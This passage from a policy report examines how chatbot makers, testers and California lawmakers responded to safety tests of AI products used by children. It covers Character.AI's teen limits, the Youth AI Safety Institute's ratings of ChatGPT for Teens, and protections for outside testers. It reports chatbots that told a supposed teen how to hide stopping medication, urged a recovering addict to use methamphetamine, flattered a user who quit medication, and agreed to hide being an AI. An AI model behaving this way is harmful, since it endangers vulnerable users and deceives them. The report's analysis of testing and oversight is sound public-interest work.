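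ParentsTogether Action had recorded a similar failure in 2025, when a character explained to a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking antidepressants. If the age checks work, the limit should keep most such conversations away from children, but the same weakness remained for adults. Five characters are too few to show how common this weakness is, but they support a warning from Meetali Jain, another lawyer for families suing the company. When the company announced the limit, she said the change left in place the design features that make people emotionally dependent, and that these also affect adults.

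That same month, the company agreed to settle several lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. A settlement compensates families, but it removes one way for the public to learn what the company knew about its characters and which warnings led it to act.

### The five cases compared

The table adds Amazon's removal of AI toys to the five cases, because it was a different kind of change from Kumma's repair.

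| Case | Type of change | Speed | Evidence of lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Google removed a label | Days | Label still missing in 2023; no evidence of better recognition |
| Gemini's images | Google paused pictures of people, then rebuilt the feature | Days for the pause, six months for the return | No published repeat of the original test; a later model produced stereotypes |
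| ChatGPT's flattery | OpenAI withdrew an update, then added a test and released a new model | Three days to begin the rollback, just over three months for the new model | Large falls in OpenAI's measurements; other tests still find flattery |
| Kumma | OpenAI suspended the maker, which stopped sales and added safeguards | One day for the suspension, about a week for the repair | Passed PIRG's tests after one month and one year |
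| AI toys on Amazon | Amazon removed most of them and required approval | Nine days after the coalition's letter | Too recent to judge; some toys slipped through |
| Character.AI | The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s | About eight weeks after the test, a year after the first lawsuit over a death | Depends on age checks; therapy characters still gave adults dangerous advice |

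## Standing tests, laws and the treatment of critics

A company can undo most of the fixes described so far, because nothing obliges it to keep them. A law or court order could create that obligation. A tester who comes back regularly has no legal power, but can embarrass a company that lets a fix lapse.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

In May 2026 Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is modeled on car crash ratings and has a budget of $20 million a year. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it would test the AI products children use most, publish the results and release tests that developers can run on their own models. Its chief executive, James Steyer, hopes companies will start a "race to the top" (Duffy, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*).

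The Institute gets some of its money from companies it tests. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls OpenAI), investors and family foundations. The Institute says it alone decides on its standards and results. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars funders' current employees from its advisory board.

The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) wished the project well but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, addressed this concern in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). He said companies had no say in the tests and often yelled at his group over its ratings, and that people could judge the Institute by its rigour. Still, the insurers who pay for crash ratings save money when cars become safer, while an AI company gains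 from a good rating whether or not it deserves one.

The ratings on the Youth AI Safety Institute's site offer a first check. Common Sense Media issued the two earliest before the launch.

| Product | Date in 2026 | Rating | Funding from the maker or its foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | January | Unacceptable risk | No |
| Claude | March | Moderate risk | Yes |
| Google Search's AI features | July | Unacceptable risk | No |
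| ChatGPT for Teens | October | Unacceptable risk | Yes |

The verdict on ChatGPT for Teens suggests that funders can't buy good ratings, but four ratings are too few to rule out subtler effects, such as on which product the Institute tests next. The Institute could ease suspicion by publishing how much each company gives. *We're crash-testing AI* lists the funders but not the amounts. The amounts matter because an institute with $20 million in funding could afford to lose $2 million from AI companies, but not $12 million.

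Reed also told Hendrix that the Institute would not do advocacy. But in October it called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. The Institute was demanding that a company change its practices, so its test was advocacy-led, however carefully the Institute ran it.

Releasing tests to developers may also lead to narrow patches if the Institute grades companies only on those tests. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, repairs aimed at one benchmark hardly helped on others. The Institute could withhold some tests written in a different style, and its new partnership with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, announced in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, would be a good way to develop them.

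### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, filters and instructions that OpenAI switches on for users aged 13 to 17. The Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, shortly before the launch on 18 August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. These two tests are easier to compare than CCDH's successive reports, because CCDH changed its prompts between reports.

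The Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. But some protections had become worse, and after the launch ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have referred the user to a crisis service.

The Institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but it had no control group. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks for reasons unrelated to the teen mode. Because OpenAI introduced the mode gradually, the Institute could have compared accounts that already had it with those that didn't yet.

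OpenAI rejected several of the findings, as Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids*. The sharpest disagreement concerns alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts but received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations, so the Institute inferred that they depend on a teenager's history rather than on the severity of a message. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before linking was complete.

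Both explanations fit the older accounts, which had a longer history and enough time to finish linking. A tester could find out which is right by linking a new account, waiting two days and starting the same conversation. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who has just linked an account may wrongly believe that the alerts are working.

OpenAI said that its much larger data showed more crisis hotline information reaching under-18s during the period. Both sides could be right. If 1,000 teenagers needed a referral, and ChatGPT gave one to 650 before the launch and 740 afterwards, it would be giving more referrals but still missing 26% of the cases.

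The Institute and OpenAI also disagree about what some features are for. During Study Hours, ChatGPT is meant to tutor teenagers instead of giving them answers, but they can leave this mode by deleting a short prefix. The Institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI says it deliberately made the feature flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. Retesting can't resolve this disagreement, but OpenAI could tell parents plainly that teenagers can leave Study Hours.

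### Deaths and tests in California's first chatbot law

In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027 they must also send the state a yearly report.

Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill for legislators, which shows what evidence the legislators had. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff's April 2025 analysis, *SB 243* (2025), concentrated on lawsuits and news reports about teenagers. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, linked the bill to the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

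By July, legislators were also reading about chatbot tests. *SB 243* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how Wired got a customer service bot to agree to hide that it was an AI. It also quotes a chatbot that urged a recovering addict, in a scenario written by researchers, to take "a small hit" of methamphetamine. Another example is ChatGPT's praise for a user who had stopped taking medication, a response from the version OpenAI withdrew in April.

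The ChatGPT example can't have prompted the bill's main requirements, because the bill already included the suicide procedure, the reminders, the yearly report and regular audits when OpenAI withdrew the update, about three weeks after the April hearing. Wired's 2024 test was early enough to have influenced the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but neither analysis shows that it did. Setzer's death and the campaign by his mother, Megan Garcia, are much better documented causes. Garcia testified at several hearings, according to Senator Padilla's office.

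The final law omitted the bill's audit requirement, the provision most likely to show whether a company kept its safeguards working after legislators turned to other issues.

### The ballot measure and the 2026 law

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the stricter bill. The two organisations then planned rival ballot measures. OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children using certain AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026).

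In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a joint ballot measure. Its main terms included age checks, parental controls, yearly risk assessments and independent audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI had probably sought the compromise because it feared a ban. If the advocates were right, the prospect of a public vote changed OpenAI's position more than any single test had, much as Baron's theory of bargaining would predict.

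Other campaigners objected, and in March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies shouldn't write the rules that govern them. Another critic told LAist that legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure once voters had approved it. That would have made it hard to weaken the protections after public attention faded, but also to strengthen them when testers found new failures.

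Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, and legislators used its framework for new bills. Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that lawmakers named the bill after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI, and that OpenAI supported it. The law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

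*SB 1119* (2026), the July analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the fullest account of how the law would work, though it describes the bill as it stood ten weeks before the signing. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If negligence affected 1,000 children, the penalty could reach $5 million. The risk of such a penalty would give a company a legal reason to spend that much on retraining a model, even if it had no commercial reason to do so.

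The bill also restored independent audits, which would take place every year. The state attorney general has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules, and the first audits would follow 180 days later. If the attorney general takes all the time allowed, the audits would start at the end of June 2028, almost three years after CCDH published *Fake Friend*. The audit reports would be confidential, although the attorney general could share them with researchers.

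The staff again relied mostly on deaths, violent attacks and lawsuits. They also quoted a letter in which 42 state attorneys general listed disturbing conversations between chatbots and children. The analysis describes the examples as reports from parents, but at least one probably came from a test. In it, a chatbot told "a child account user" to stop taking psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. ParentsTogether Action's researchers had recorded a very similar conversation while posing as a 13-year-old.

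Citation counts can overstate or understate a test's influence on a bill. Staff may cite a test that had no influence because it illustrates a point well. A test may also influence a bill after the record has stopped showing where the test came from.

Industry groups told the committee that the requirements were too prescriptive and would cost start-ups disproportionately. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warned that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules without protecting children. Ambrose recommended parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms instead of bans and age verification. The concern about start-ups has some merit, because an audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. But the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens suggests that parental controls also need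 independent checks.

Newsom had signed separate laws on AI oversight, which Anthropic supported, the day before. They require the state to write rules for independent organisations that evaluate AI models and to keep a register of auditors who are financially independent of the companies they audit, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute might not qualify to audit Claude under such a standard, because Anthropic helps fund it.

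### Toys and sexualised images

Demonstrations probably mattered more to California's four-year ban on AI toys. When Padilla introduced the bill in January 2026, news reports linked it to PIRG's test of Kumma two months earlier. No child's death seems to have been publicly linked to an AI toy, so tests must have made up much of the evidence. The ban makes no exception for toys that, like Kumma, passed a retest.

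With sexualised images, publicity mainly sped up laws that had already been passed. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, seven months before Grok's images spread widely on X, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown reports that they didn't consent. Britain had also passed a law against creating such images in 2025 but hadn't brought it into force. On 12 January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal, the government announced that it would, and the offence took effect the next month. CCDH published its estimate of 3 million images too late to influence that announcement.

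### Federal demands and state lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission went further in 2026 than in its 2025 inquiry. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is examining possible violations of consumer protection law. Its reported interest in incidents, safeguards and privacy doesn't suggest that any particular campaign group's test prompted the investigation.

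The subpoenas could still give the agency the dated internal records that outsiders have lacked. The public would see them only if the agency published them or used them in court.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. Tests are useful in this kind of case because a state can use them to compare what the company promised with what the product did, without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

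CCDH's statement that its research is helping Oregon's suit is plausible, but it means that the research is useful as evidence, not that it prompted Oregon to sue. If the states win or settle, a court could order OpenAI to maintain specific safeguards and report on them. Such an order would bind the company more firmly than any promise it has made after a demonstration.

### Action against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

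Testers have also faced legal action. In July 2023 X sued CCDH over its reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and of using another organisation's login to reach a data tool. It said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

In March 2024, federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. A platform can have good reasons to control automated data collection, such as protecting its users' privacy, but X sought damages for what advertisers did after reading the reports. It didn't sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

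In December 2025, the US State Department announced that it would bar the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans from the country. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to coerce American platforms into censorship. Ahmed is British but is a permanent resident of the United States, with an American wife and child. He sued, and on 25 December a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

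Both disputes concerned CCDH's work on social media, not its chatbot tests, and neither stopped those tests. The group published its findings on Grok a month after the visa announcement and tested ChatGPT again in November 2026. The effect on smaller groups is harder to judge because tests that are never run leave no record. A lawsuit, or even a legal letter like the one Tesla sent to the Dawn Project, may persuade a group without lawyers to drop a test.

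### Terms that forbid outside testing

Many of the tests in the previous sections probably broke the companies' terms of service. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reports that OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass its safeguards. Character.AI forbids users from misrepresenting who they are, and Google restricts misleading activity. An adult who opens an account posing as a depressed 13-year-old would probably break all of these rules.

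Companies have sensible reasons for such terms. They can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, because both send the same messages. A published trick may help people who want to cause harm, and a tester who gets a chatbot to reveal its training data may expose someone's private information. Thousands of fake teenage accounts could also distort the data a company uses to estimate its users' ages.

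Tests that involve children also carry legal risks for the testers. Ticong describes a project in which contractors for Meta posed as minors to question ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round, completed in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. Former workers worried that sexual prompts about minors might create material that was illegal to produce or keep.

Meta called the project responsible and standard industry practice. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, disagreed because the project was so large, lasted for months and relied on accounts that posed as children. But if Meta considers such tests necessary for safety, it would find it hard to argue that campaign groups should never run them.

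There seems to be no public case of a chatbot company suing a campaign group over a safety test that broke its terms. Testers are more likely to lose their accounts. The image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its software could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A suspension can also prevent a retest, unless the tester opens a new account and breaks the terms again.

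### Reporting flaws and protecting testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative borrowed from software security, where many companies publish an address for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who look for them in good faith.

Under their proposal, testers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw, and would follow agreed rules on avoiding harm. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including harmful answers as well as security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules (a "safe harbour"). A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw.

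Such a centre could have helped with AI toys, since a formal report on Kumma would at least have removed any doubt about whether GoLabs knew of the problem before its panda failed in the same way. A reporting system also needs someone to deal with the reports. CCDH got almost no replies when it used OpenAI's official form.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the team's earlier paper in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected testers to find jailbreaks, but OpenAI has required participants in some of these programmes to sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't use their findings to put public pressure on the company. When Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers and asked users to report them through the product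 instead.

California's SB 1119, as the Assembly committee described it in July 2026, would require chatbot companies to let anyone report a child safety incident and see other people's reports. A campaign group could then check whether a company had known about a failure before the group published it. The committee's summary includes no protection for a tester who breaks a company's terms to find an incident.

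The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI offers more protection on this point. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code. Signatories promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' private data alone. But the chapter deals with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a group testing what a chatbot tells a 13-year-old about dieting would still have to rely on the company's goodwill.
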